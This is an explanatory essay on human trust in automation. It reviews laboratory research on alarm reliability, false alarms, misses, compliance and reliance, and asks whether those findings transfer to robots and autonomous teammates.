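# Trust in alarms, robots and machine teammates: whether laboratory findings on alarm systems transfer to complex autonomy

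## What is meant by trust, alarm, autonomy and transfer

A smoke detector either sounds or stays silent, and the people in the house either get up or keep sleeping. A ground robot searching a building plans a route, asks its operator for help when it reaches a locked door, and changes its plan based on the answer. People must decide how far to trust either machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have learned much of what they know about that decision from simple devices like the smoke detector, because these fit easily into laboratory tasks and their errors are easy to count. Designers now apply the findings to machines more like the robot. Whether they should depends on the finding and on what we mean by trust, by autonomy, and by a finding "holding" for a new machine.

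### Trust, and acting on it

Research on machines usually takes its definition of trust from a review article, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The article defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, either another person or a machine, will help them achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The situation matters as much as the agent. A cook watching a smoking pan does not need to trust the smoke detector because he can see the smoke, but the question of trust arises for his lodger, who is asleep upstairs and both uncertain and vulnerable.

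Other writers put trust elsewhere. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition dominates research on trust between people, treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is an intention. Some equate it with the act of depending. Lee and See bring order to this with a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour so far as circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude. The behaviour, which consists in leaving a task to the machine or acting on what it indicates, is dependence. (Lee and See call it reliance, but alarm researchers use that word more narrowly.)

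People's attitude to a system often doesn't match their behaviour. A tenant who thinks the stairwell detector is worthless may still leave the building when it sounds, because the neighbours are leaving. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may leave it off because she has no time to engage it. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, describes work in which a robot's errors lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness without changing whether they followed its advice. An experimenter who had only counted how often people followed the robot would have concluded that errors did not reduce trust.

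How much the attitude of trust affects behaviour is an open question. Lewis and colleagues apply a sensible test, counting trust as a link between a machine's reliability and a person's behaviour only if it predicts the behaviour better than reliability alone. Trust has not always passed this test in alarm research. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, begin by noting that recent studies had failed to show that trust plays this linking role. Chancey (2013), in *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors*, concluded that other variables may predict responses better, and warned against defining trust as a type of behaviour.

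Trustworthiness, by contrast, is what the machine can actually do. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches that capability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to overuse ("misuse" in the literature), and distrust tends to lead to underuse ("disuse"). In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

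Trust needs to do more than roughly match a machine's capability on average. Lee and See also ask how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability (resolution) and whether it attaches to the right component at the right moment (specificity). Suppose a house has six smoke detectors, and the one above the toaster often gives false alarms. The residents' trust is specific if they stop believing only that detector, and system-wide if they stop believing all six. People with system-wide trust judge several machines, or several parts of one machine, as a single unit, so one bad part lowers their trust in the good ones. Trust also rises and falls with experience from one interaction to the next, which researchers call trust dynamics.

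### Performance, process and purpose

People can have different reasons for trusting the same machine. Lee and See sort these into three grounds.

Performance is what the machine does now and has done so far. The smoke detector, for example, sounded last winter when a pan caught fire. Process is how the machine works and whether that way of working suits the situation. A resident who knows that the detector reacts to particles in the air will not be surprised when steam from the shower sets it off. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether its owner uses it for that purpose. They built the detector to wake people when there is smoke, so having one is no reason to feel safe from carbon monoxide.

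People infer one ground for trust from another, for instance a sound mechanism from a good record. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust can be quite stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. In that research the corresponding grounds are ability, integrity and benevolence. Hardly anyone credits a smoke detector with benevolence, but people may well see something like it, or a lack of it, in a robot. This is one reason findings about alarms might not transfer to robots.

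Lewis and colleagues note that the evidence for grounds for trust other than performance has typically consisted of correlations between questionnaire answers and use of the automation. The three grounds are therefore better established as a way to sort people's reasons for trust than as an account of which reasons influence them.

### Signals and silence

A signalling system, or "alarm" in everyday language, is a device that reads a sensor and either gives a signal or stays silent. A false alarm is a signal when nothing is wrong, as when a smoke detector sounds over burnt toast. A miss is silence when something is wrong, as when the detector stays quiet during a fire. Reliability is the share of occasions on which the device is right. Error bias is whether its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses. A manufacturer has some choice in this, because a detector that reacts to a thin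 wisp of smoke will miss few fires but give many false alarms.

Experimenters can vary the two properties separately. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, gave participants a flight simulation and a signalling system that was right 90 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for the rest.

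Reliability alone can be misleading. Suppose a hypothetical fire detector runs for 10,000 nights, with a fire on ten of them. It sounds at nine of the ten fires and on 100 nights without a fire. It is right on 9,899 nights, a reliability of about 99 per cent, yet only nine of its 109 alarms are for real fires. A broken detector that never sounded would score higher, because it would be right on 9,990 nights.

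*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two forms of dependence on such a device, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as the system indicates when it gives a signal, such as leaving the house when a smoke alarm sounds. Reliance is acting as if all is well when the system is silent, such as staying asleep instead of going downstairs to check for smoke.

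*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) sets out the probabilities behind the distinction. The positive predictive value is the chance that something is wrong when the device sounds. For the invented detector this is 9 in 109, or about 8 per cent, and false alarms lower it. The negative predictive value is the chance that all is well when the device is quiet. Here it is 9,890 in 9,891, and misses lower it. On Meyer's analysis, a rational person's compliance should depend only on the positive predictive value, and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Experiments broadly agree that false alarms lower compliance and misses lower reliance, though Wiczorek and colleagues found that the two responses are not fully independent.

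Both values also depend on how common the danger is, which matters for transfer. In the task Wiczorek and colleagues used, half of the images contained the target that participants had to find. If fires broke out on half of all nights, about 99 in every 100 alarms from the invented detector would be genuine. Alarms from identical devices can therefore deserve very different responses in a laboratory and in a house.

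### Automation, autonomy and teams

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A smoke detector is a simple form of automation by this definition. Autonomy is a machine's ability to take over functions usually given to people, for longer periods and with less intervention. The NASA paper *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie, uses a similar definition.

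In this sense, autonomy comes in degrees. The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* used four levels. Software agents detected objects on a mission, then either left the participant to identify them, suggested an identification, marked an identification and waited for approval, or marked one and went ahead unless the participant changed it. Autonomy also varies on more than one scale. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, the ability to choose one's own goals. A robot that finds its own way to a destination someone else picked is high in self-sufficiency but low in self-directedness.

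Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, draw a sharper distinction between automation, which works within limits that its designers or operators set beforehand, and autonomy, which can respond to situations its designers did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions. They concede that, because all machines are deterministic and algorithmic, the distinction lies "in the eye of the human beholder". They give the example of a pilot who trusts an autopilot with his safety without worry but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced his wingman on a dangerous mission, even though both machines are sophisticated and his life depends on both.

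Human-robot interaction is the study of how people work with robots, machines that sense and act in the physical world. Human-autonomy teaming is the study of people and autonomous systems that work interdependently and adaptively toward a shared goal. Some theorists hold that such teaming calls for a different idea of trust. McNeese's *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* lists the criteria that 76 empirical studies of such teams met. A team must have two or more members who work interdependently toward a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency, so a smoke detector falls well short of qualifying.

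Researchers dispute all of these boundaries. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) found no consistent definition or terminology in the literature, and they object that "autonomy" can refer to the person's freedom, the machine's, or a feature of the relationship between them. According to *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, people tend to see an AI system as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. Participants may therefore think they are using a tool even when a study meets every criterion for a team.

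What a machine is doing at a given moment is a better guide to whether alarm findings transfer than what the machine is called. When the ground robot asks for help, it acts much like a signalling system. A needless request resembles a false alarm, and driving on into a stairwell without asking resembles a miss. When the robot chooses one corridor over another, there is no signal to comply with or silence to rely on, so the terms used for alarms describe its behaviour much less well.

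### Four senses of transfer

A finding transfers when it holds for another kind of system. Its direction, its size, the psychological mechanism behind it, and the design advice people draw from it can each transfer without the others.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that more frequent false alarms in a laboratory task cut compliance from 90 per cent to 60. If a robot keeps asking for help it does not need, its operator's compliance may also fall, but only from 90 per cent to 85, because he can check the robot's camera before deciding and because a robot he ignores stands still and holds up the job. Only the direction of the effect has transferred, not its size. A manager who planned staffing around the laboratory figure would overestimate how often operators ignore the robot.

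Two effects can go in the same direction but have different mechanisms. Lewis and colleagues review a comparison between automated and human partners in which faults lowered trust in both. With the automated partner, only the gap between participants' trust in it and their confidence in themselves predicted whether they handed over the task. With the human partner, participants' view of their own reputation also mattered, and those who thought that others saw them as trustworthy were more likely to keep control.

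Some design advice depends on why operators respond as they do, and some hardly does. Reducing needless requests for help is good advice whether operators ignore them out of distrust or because they lack time, but adding an explanation to restore trust works only if lost trust was the cause.

A finding can fail to transfer even between systems that differ less than a smoke detector and a robot do. In one study that Lewis and colleagues discuss, people used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence and took manual control when it did not. A later study with a higher level of automation did not obtain similar results. Findings can also differ between groups of people. Lee and See cite work in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did, and they advise checking findings again before extending them from one culture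 to another. Applying a laboratory result from students using a simple alarm to complex autonomy may involve a change in both the users and the machine.

Designers need to know which laboratory findings transfer to complex autonomy because they are already planning systems around those findings. Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie describe a future in which a small team of remote operators manages many highly automated aircraft, with as many aircraft per operator as possible. An operator with too little trust may feel compelled to keep checking the raw data from each aircraft, which raises workload and defeats the purpose of the arrangement. An operator with too much trust may not check the data when it matters.

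Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, observe that official guidelines for trustworthy AI, including those of the European Union and China, mainly set requirements for developers and pay too little attention to how users come to trust a system. They also maintain that research on earlier automation remains relevant because it points to the factors that matter. That may well be right, but it concerns at most the direction of the effects. An authority deciding how many aircraft one person may supervise also needs to know their size.

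## Laboratory experiments on alarms

Measuring the size of an effect requires experiments in which someone has counted the errors. Alarm research has many, and most share a design. The participant has a main task that needs steady attention, such as flying a simulated aircraft, and must also respond when something else, usually a gauge, shows a failure. A signalling system monitors the gauge. The experimenter decides in advance how many errors the system will make and whether they will be false alarms or misses.

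The main task gives participants a reason to want the alarm, since they cannot watch the gauge and fly well at the same time. It also helps researchers measure reliance on a silent alarm, which is otherwise hard to detect because a person who relies on it does nothing. If participants fly worse while the alarm is silent, they are probably watching the gauge instead of relying on the alarm.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a typical alarm experiment. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Illinois, paid $9 an hour plus bonuses, used a joystick to follow a target that kept drifting away. They also had to check a gauge below it, which the experimenters had deliberately made hard to read, and press a key if its value left a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. After practice they did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the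 value left the safe range in half of them. Some participants had no aid. Others had a voice alert that was either always right or right 60 per cent of the time. The less reliable alert made only false alarms for some participants and only misses for others.

### Sensitivity, threshold and rare dangers

No smoke detector can perfectly separate burnt toast from a smouldering sofa, because both put particles in the air and the toast sometimes produces more. Signal detection theory describes this problem with two overlapping bell curves, one for the sensor's readings when all is well and one for its readings when something is wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations. The threshold is the reading at which the device starts to signal. A better sensor moves the curves apart and so reduces both false alarms and misses, whereas moving the threshold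 reduces one but increases the other.

Researchers calculate a device's sensitivity (d′) from its detection rate, which is the share of dangers it detects, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of safe intervals in which it sounds. The formula is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. They use the same formula for people, and for a person and a device working together.

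Suppose a device monitors a machine for 1,000 intervals, 20 of which contain a danger. It detects 95 per cent of dangers and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its d′ is about 3.3, higher than that of most of the imperfect aids in these experiments. It gives 19 true alarms and misses one danger, but it also gives 49 false alarms, 5 per cent of the 980 safe intervals. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 per cent, are true. When it stays silent, it is correct 931 times out of 932.

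The false alarms outnumber the true ones because safe intervals outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to one. If p is the share of intervals with a danger, the share of alarms that are true is

p × detection rate ÷ [p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate].

When the probability of a hazard, p, rises from 2 to 50 per cent, the share of the device's alarms that are true rises from 28 to 95 per cent, even though its sensor and threshold are unchanged.

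A designer could raise the threshold until the device sounded in only 1 per cent of safe intervals. The device would then give about ten false alarms, and roughly 63 per cent of its alarms would be true, but it would catch only about 17 of the 20 dangers. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes the opposite choice, a "fail-safe approach", in almost all safety-related workplaces. Designers there set thresholds very low because a missed event may be a disaster, so most alarms are false.

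### Crying wolf

People who keep hearing false alarms respond more slowly and less often. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984). Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described the pattern more precisely in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995). In probability matching, the share of alarms people respond to is roughly the share that are true.

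Matching is a poor policy for someone who has no information besides the alarm. A person who matched the device above would answer about 19 of its 68 alarms. If she could not tell true alarms from false ones, she would answer about five of the 19 true alarms. If a wasted trip and an unanswered danger are equally bad for her, she should ignore every alarm, which would make her right 72 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent by matching. If an unanswered danger is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wasted trip, she should answer every alarm.

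When 28 per cent of alarms are true, an operator who checks a gauge before deciding and identifies the true alarms perfectly will respond to 28 per cent of them without making a mistake. An operator who cannot check may respond at the same rate by matching it to the share of alarms that are true. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence of distrust unless the experimenter also knows what other information the operator had. Operators of robots and drones often have a good deal of other information.

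### Do false alarms and misses act separately?

On Meyer's analysis, false alarms should change only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006). In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots, flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. An automated aid sounded an alert when it diagnosed a system failure. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

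The evidence for independence was weak. Dixon and colleagues later explained that false alarms had appeared to affect both behaviours, but the measures were too insensitive to show whether they did. Participants in these early studies typically encountered only two or three errors of the more common kind. The gauges also had green and red zones, so checking them took almost no effort.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the work with an eye tracker in another small experiment, reported in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Frequent false alarms drew participants' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. Under the independence account, only misses should do that, since a person who expects false alarms has no reason to check the gauges while the aid is silent.

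The joystick experiment was a stronger test because participants met 32 errors of one kind and the tracking task recorded their performance continuously. False alarms reduced compliance. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. People with no aid took 0.91 seconds to notice a failure, so they responded faster than people whose aid gave many false alarms. Misses did not reduce compliance, as participants with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid.

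False alarms also lowered reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. Participants with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked worse than those with the perfect aid, even on trials where nothing was wrong and the aid stayed silent throughout. They kept checking the gauge before the voice alert, even though their aid never missed a failure and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect.

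Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. False alarms are noticeable and annoying, so people may come to think of the aid as error-prone in general. Frequent alerts may also break people's concentration. Or participants may look at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert, though this should have made them respond faster, and they responded more slowly. The preparation explanation still deserves some weight, because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. When an alert is almost certain, it is sensible to look at the gauge at the start of a trial, whether or not one trusts the aid when it is silent. The experiment was also small, with only seven or eight people in each condition.

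Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler found the same asymmetry by another method. They varied the accuracy of the alarms and of the silences, and estimated how much evidence a participant needed before reporting a target. A participant who complies with the system needs less evidence after an alarm, and one who relies on it needs more evidence when there is no alarm. Compliance depended only on the accuracy of the alarms. Reliance depended on the accuracy of the silences, as it should, but also on the accuracy of the alarms. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, the journal article on this test, reports the same pattern in response times but not in participants' confidence ratings.

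Experiments in two laboratories, using different tasks, thus found that false alarms can affect reliance as well as compliance, while misses don't affect compliance. Researchers returned to the question in 2026 with a new drone simulation. Dixon and colleagues conclude that designers should treat false alarms as more harmful than misses. That holds for performance in their task, but the consequences of a missed failure there were a red flash on the screen and perhaps a smaller bonus, so the result doesn't justify accepting more misses in a fire alarm.

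### Whether trust is the link

A common explanation for the separate effects was that people have two kinds of trust, in the system's signals and in its silences. False alarms would lower trust in signals and so reduce compliance, while misses would lower trust in silences and so reduce reliance. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested this in Chancey's flight-simulation experiment. Each of the 88 participants used the signalling system at both 90 and 60 per cent reliability, with errors that were either mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Half worked under high risk and half under low risk, and all rated their trust in the system based on its performance, process and purpose.

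The behaviour fitted Meyer's original account better than the results of the joystick experiment had. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

To find out whether trust produced these effects, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another occurs through a third. In an invented example, a higher false-alarm rate lowers trust by two points on a questionnaire, and among people who face the same false-alarm rate, each extra point of trust goes with 10 percentage points more compliance. The change in trust then accounts for a 20-point drop in compliance. If compliance fell by 30 points in total, the other 10 came about in some other way. If people with more trust had complied no more than others facing the same false-alarm rate, trust would account for none of the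 drop, even if it had fallen sharply.

Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such mediation of the effect of misses on reliance. Chancey and Handley tested the second effect with a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit models with and without a link through trust. An ordinary significance test could only have failed to find a link, which might just mean that the study was too small.

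When the researchers examined the three grounds of trust separately, they found indirect effects through them only in the high-risk group. False alarms affected compliance through purpose, people's view of what the system was for, and reliance through process, people's view of how it worked. False alarms had no overall effect on reliance, but a small effect through one ground can disappear in the total. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey also tested the order of the grounds. The effects of false alarms ran first through performance and then through the other grounds, which fits Lee and See's claim that people infer one ground from another. Misses did not affect reliance through any of the three grounds.

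Chancey and Handley conclude that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust. They propose that trust guides behaviour only when a person faces a salient choice and takes some risk by depending on the system. A person has to choose whether to respond when an alarm sounds, but silence requires no such choice. After several misses, a participant may start checking the gauge more often without deciding whether she trusts the silence, much as a driver with a faulty fuel gauge gets into the habit of filling up early.

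If that is right, training to restore trust could help after a run of false alarms but should do little after a run of misses. Operators who have become used to checking would need a better system, or at least practice in dividing their attention.

The conclusion rests on one experiment, and the results for the separate grounds come from the 44 people in the high-risk group. The experimenters set the error rates but could only measure trust, so people who trusted the alarms more may also have kept a better count of how often the alarms were right, and that count may have driven their compliance. In an earlier study with 44 participants and the same two levels of reliability, Chancey found that trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how fast they reacted. Trust did not explain any effect of error bias on either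 measure.

### Good aids that people underuse, and poor ones they overuse

The joystick experiment showed that an unreliable aid can be worse than none, so researchers have looked for the reliability below which aids stop helping. Wickens and Dixon (2007) synthesized the literature and put it at about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit displays, gives a similar threshold of around 75 per cent, and *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) cites work that associates a reliability of 67 per cent with gains in performance.

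An accuracy of 70 per cent is a poor pass mark for an alarm, because where danger is rare, a broken device that never sounds will be right far more often than that. The accuracy at which an aid becomes useful also depends on the user. An aid that is right 75 per cent of the time may help a beginner but hinder an expert.

The cockpit paper adds that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better to ignore it. Wiczorek and Meyer found this error and its opposite in one experiment. Eighty students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors, judging from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Half the products were faulty. The students first worked alone and reached a sensitivity of 1.79, or about four correct judgements in five. Then each worked with an aid that showed a red bar for "sort out" or a green bar for "pass". One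 group's aid was much better than they were, with a sensitivity of 2.6 and 90 per cent of its cues correct. The other group's aid was worse than they were, with a sensitivity of 1.05 and 70 per cent correct.

With the better aid and no feedback on their decisions, the students scored 2.0, which was not significantly better than working alone. They would have scored 2.6 by copying the aid. When they learned after each decision whether they had been right, they scored 2.48. With the worse aid they scored about 1.6, below their unaided level, and feedback made no difference.

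Students followed some of the worse aid's advice even though they rated their trust in it well below their confidence in their own judgement, and that confidence did not predict how much they used an aid. These results fit poorly with the usual explanation for underuse, which is that people compare their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves and go with whichever is higher. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate. They feel that they should take some of its advice because it is there to help, and contribute something themselves because the task is theirs. This would lead them to underuse a very good aid and overuse a bad one. The idea would matter for machine teammates if it were true, but the experiment did not test it directly.

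Trust after training predicted reliance in this experiment (a correlation of 0.31), but not compliance. Chancey and Handley found the reverse. One possible reason is that this aid was never silent. A person can accept or reject the advice given by a green bar marked "pass", and Chancey and Handley think trust requires that kind of choice. That would explain why trust was linked to reliance here, but not why it had no link to compliance. The correlation also pools both groups, and the students with the better aid trusted it more and relied on it more, so part of the correlation may reflect only the quality of the aids.

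Feedback also increased the students' compliance and reliance without significantly changing their trust ratings. Designers may therefore be able to help people make better use of a good aid without changing how much they trust it.

### Telling people about false alarms

If designers cannot avoid false alarms, they could at least warn people to expect them. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*. Seventy adults, mostly students, looked for naval mines in sonar images of the seabed, into which the researchers had inserted artificial mines on half the trials. In some blocks of trials, an aid drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. The researchers changed the aid's threshold between blocks, but it was right on 83 per cent of trials at both settings. One setting gave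 six false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images, and the other gave 12 false alarms and five misses. The researchers told half the participants about the false-alarm rate and left the rest to find out for themselves.

Participants who had been told the aid's false alarm rate trusted it slightly more than those who had not. Doubling the false alarms did not change trust in either group. The paper's conclusion states that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants, but its analysis found no such effect. Uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did, while informed participants kept to nearly the same standard of evidence throughout. None of these differences improved participants' ability to find mines.

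The uninformed participants' behaviour is close to the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. It also fits poorly with an earlier thesis, *Type of automation failure* (2004), which found that false alarms lowered trust significantly more than misses did. The set-up probably explains much of this. Participants in the mine study received no feedback during the main blocks. As Knocton and colleagues point out, novices can easily mistake a false alarm for a real mine, and people cannot lose trust over errors they don't notice. The share of true alarms also differed little between the two settings, at 87 and 79 per cent.

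The aid was about as accurate as these participants, but it did not improve their performance. After practice, they were right on 84 per cent of images without the aid and 81 or 82 per cent with it. By a rough calculation, someone who weighed the aid's cues properly against her own judgement could have reached about 90 per cent, if her errors and the aid's were unrelated.

### What the design controls and what it leaves out

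The experimenter in these studies knows when a danger was real and can replace false alarms with misses while keeping the task the same, which no hospital or control room allows. If participants whose alarm gives false alarms behave differently from those whose alarm misses dangers, the type of error is probably the cause. Laboratory evidence on the direction of effects is therefore hard to match in real workplaces.

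The drawback is that danger is far too common in these experiments. The table compares the accuracy of alarms and silences in three of them, calculated from their designs, with the accuracy in the rare-danger example.

| Aid | Share of trials with a danger | Alarms that are true | Silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, false-alarm-prone | 50% | 56% | 100% |
| Dixon and colleagues, miss-prone | 50% | 100% | 56% |
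| Wiczorek and Meyer, better aid | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Wiczorek and Meyer, worse aid | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Knocton and colleagues, fewer false alarms | 50% | 87% | 80% |
| Knocton and colleagues, more false alarms | 50% | 79% | 88% |
| Worked example | 2% | 28% | 99.9% |

Experimenters do this because a participant who met one danger an hour would produce almost no data. But even the aid with the most false alarms in the table gave true alarms twice as often as the device in the example. At the other extreme, when an alarm's silences are almost always correct, people have little chance to learn from a miss. Researchers have observed how air traffic controllers respond to alerts for rare dangers.

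The experiments were also short. Dixon and colleagues' participants did 40 minutes of scored trials, and Wiczorek and Meyer's finished in about an hour, while a control-room operator may work with the same alarm for years. Little was at stake beyond a bonus or a lottery ticket, which matters if trust guides behaviour only under risk. Most participants were students. Wiczorek and Meyer think students and trained operators probably share the same basic mechanisms, but Knocton and colleagues are more cautious, because a trained sonar operator would spot errors that a novice misses.

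For designers of robots or drones, the most important limitation of these experiments may be that participants' actions do not affect the device. The software sets every error before the session begins, and the next trial starts on schedule whether or not the participant responded to the last alarm. In contrast, an operator who ignores a robot's request for help leaves it standing in a corridor, where it may repeat the request, try another route or block a second robot. The operator's response to one signal therefore helps determine which signals come next, and an experiment with a preset list of errors cannot measure this effect.

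## Theoretical arguments for and against transfer

Alarm experiments depend on other simplifications besides a preset list of errors. To show which simplifications matter, the table compares seven assumptions of the typical alarm task with the case of a hypothetical robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. A technician at a desk supervises this robot and several others through their cameras.

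| Assumption in the alarm task | The delivery robot |
|---|---|
| The machine has two outputs, signal and silence | It also varies its path, speed and messages, and the technician can slow it, reroute it or steer it herself |
| It has one function | It finds its position, avoids obstacles, plans routes and operates lifts, and may do one of these well and another badly |
| Every error is a false alarm or a miss | Some errors are, but a slow route is neither |
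| The outcome is clear at once | A collision is, but nobody learns how long the other route would have taken |
| Reliability is fixed | It drops in a crowded corridor and may change with new software |
| The person only checks the machine | The technician also instructs and rescues it |
| The machine has no goals | It puts one delivery ahead of another under rules the technician may not know |

The assumptions of fixed reliability and immediate outcomes also fail for ordinary alarms. Dust gradually changes a smoke detector's reliability, and a tenant who ignores a brief alarm from the stairwell may never learn what set it off. Experimenters can reproduce these conditions by changing reliability gradually or by withholding feedback, as Wiczorek and Meyer did with some of their students. They can also imitate a machine with several functions by giving participants several alarms, but adding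 alarms cannot reproduce a machine that has goals or needs its user's help.

### Four failures of a delivery robot

If the robot stops in an empty corridor because its obstacle sensor has registered something that is not there, the stop is a false alarm. If it stops 40 times in a shift and something is in the way ten of those times, the positive predictive value of a stop is 25 per cent, calculated as it would be for a smoke detector. But the technician's choice differs from that of a tenant, who can ignore a smoke alarm, because the robot has already acted on its own signal and will stand still until the sensor clears or she overrides it. If she stops believing the sensor, she may start pressing "continue" without looking at the camera, which would send the robot towards a real obstacle ten times a shift.

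If a hospital robot's sensor fails to detect a trolley and the robot drives into it, the failure is a miss. The robot's continued movement, like an alarm's silence, implies that there is no problem, so a technician who relied on it would have been watching another camera. The alarm terms fit this case well, although the person hurt may be a passing patient who never had to decide whether to trust the robot.

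Routes are better or worse by degrees, so a poor route is neither a false alarm nor a miss. An experimenter could count any route more than two minutes slower than the best one as an error, but the robot's reliability would then depend on the cut-off, and might be 95 per cent at two minutes and 70 per cent at one. Whether a route is poor also depends on people's goals. The long way round may spare a ward of sleeping patients or leave the main lift free for a stretcher. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a US expert committee, warns that people may distrust an AI system that performs well because it acts on wider information than they have. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review article, describes two kinds of harm for which alarm research has no category. A machine can harm its teammates even when it completes a task, either by doing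 it in an unexpected way or by doing it as expected with an unwelcome result.

Failing to ask for help looks more like a miss. The robot keeps pressing the button of a broken lift while a ward waits for insulin, and the technician hears nothing. The trade-off between the two kinds of error also carries over. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* notes that a machine that asks for help all the time is almost useless, and one that never asks will too often act unacceptably or fail to act. But whether there is a fire doesn't depend on whether anyone is free to put it out, while whether the robot should ask depends partly on the technician. According to the review, the machine must work out what it cannot do, who might be able to help, and whether that person has the time and information to do so. A request that arrives while she is dealing with a collision may be useless even if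 the robot needs help. An experimenter would therefore have to take her workload into account when scoring requests as right or wrong.

### Why findings might transfer

The narrowest argument for transfer, and the hardest to dispute, is that robots contain detectors, such as obstacle sensors. When dangers are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, whether or not it is part of a robot. How people respond to a detector's errors is a psychological question, but there is no obvious reason why mounting it on a robot would reverse the direction of the effects found in the laboratory.

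Lee and See's definition of trust applies to any agent "that actively interacts with the environment" on someone's behalf, which fits the delivery robot better than a smoke detector. They also argue that trust guides people most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure can prescribe what to do, and that it matters less in stable, well-structured settings. An alarm experiment with one gauge and a fixed rule for responding is highly structured. If Lee and See are right, alarm research, which has found weak and inconsistent links between trust and behaviour, may underestimate how much trust matters with robots.

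Support for transfer also comes from studies in which people responded socially to computers. Dominant users, for example, tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". These findings support applying research on trust between people to machines, but they don't particularly favour research on alarms. If robots provoke stronger social responses than alarms do, studies of human partners may be the better guide to trust in robots.

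Chancey and colleagues describe a NASA programme that bases its theory of human-autonomy teaming on three grounds of trust: performance, process and purpose. The theory treats these as mental models, or the user's working understanding of the machine. The designer also has a mental model of the machine and conveys it through displays, instructions and training. According to the theory, the closer the user's model is to the designer's, the better calibrated the user's trust will be.

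To measure how closely an operator's understanding of a system matches its designer's, Chancey and colleagues suggest Pathfinder, a statistical technique that represents a person's knowledge as a network of linked concepts. A score from 0 to 1 then measures how much the links in two networks overlap. Suppose a designer's network links "detour" to "closed landing site", while a drone operator's links it to "fault". The mismatch would lower the operator's score, and she would probably lose trust in a drone that was correctly detouring around fog.

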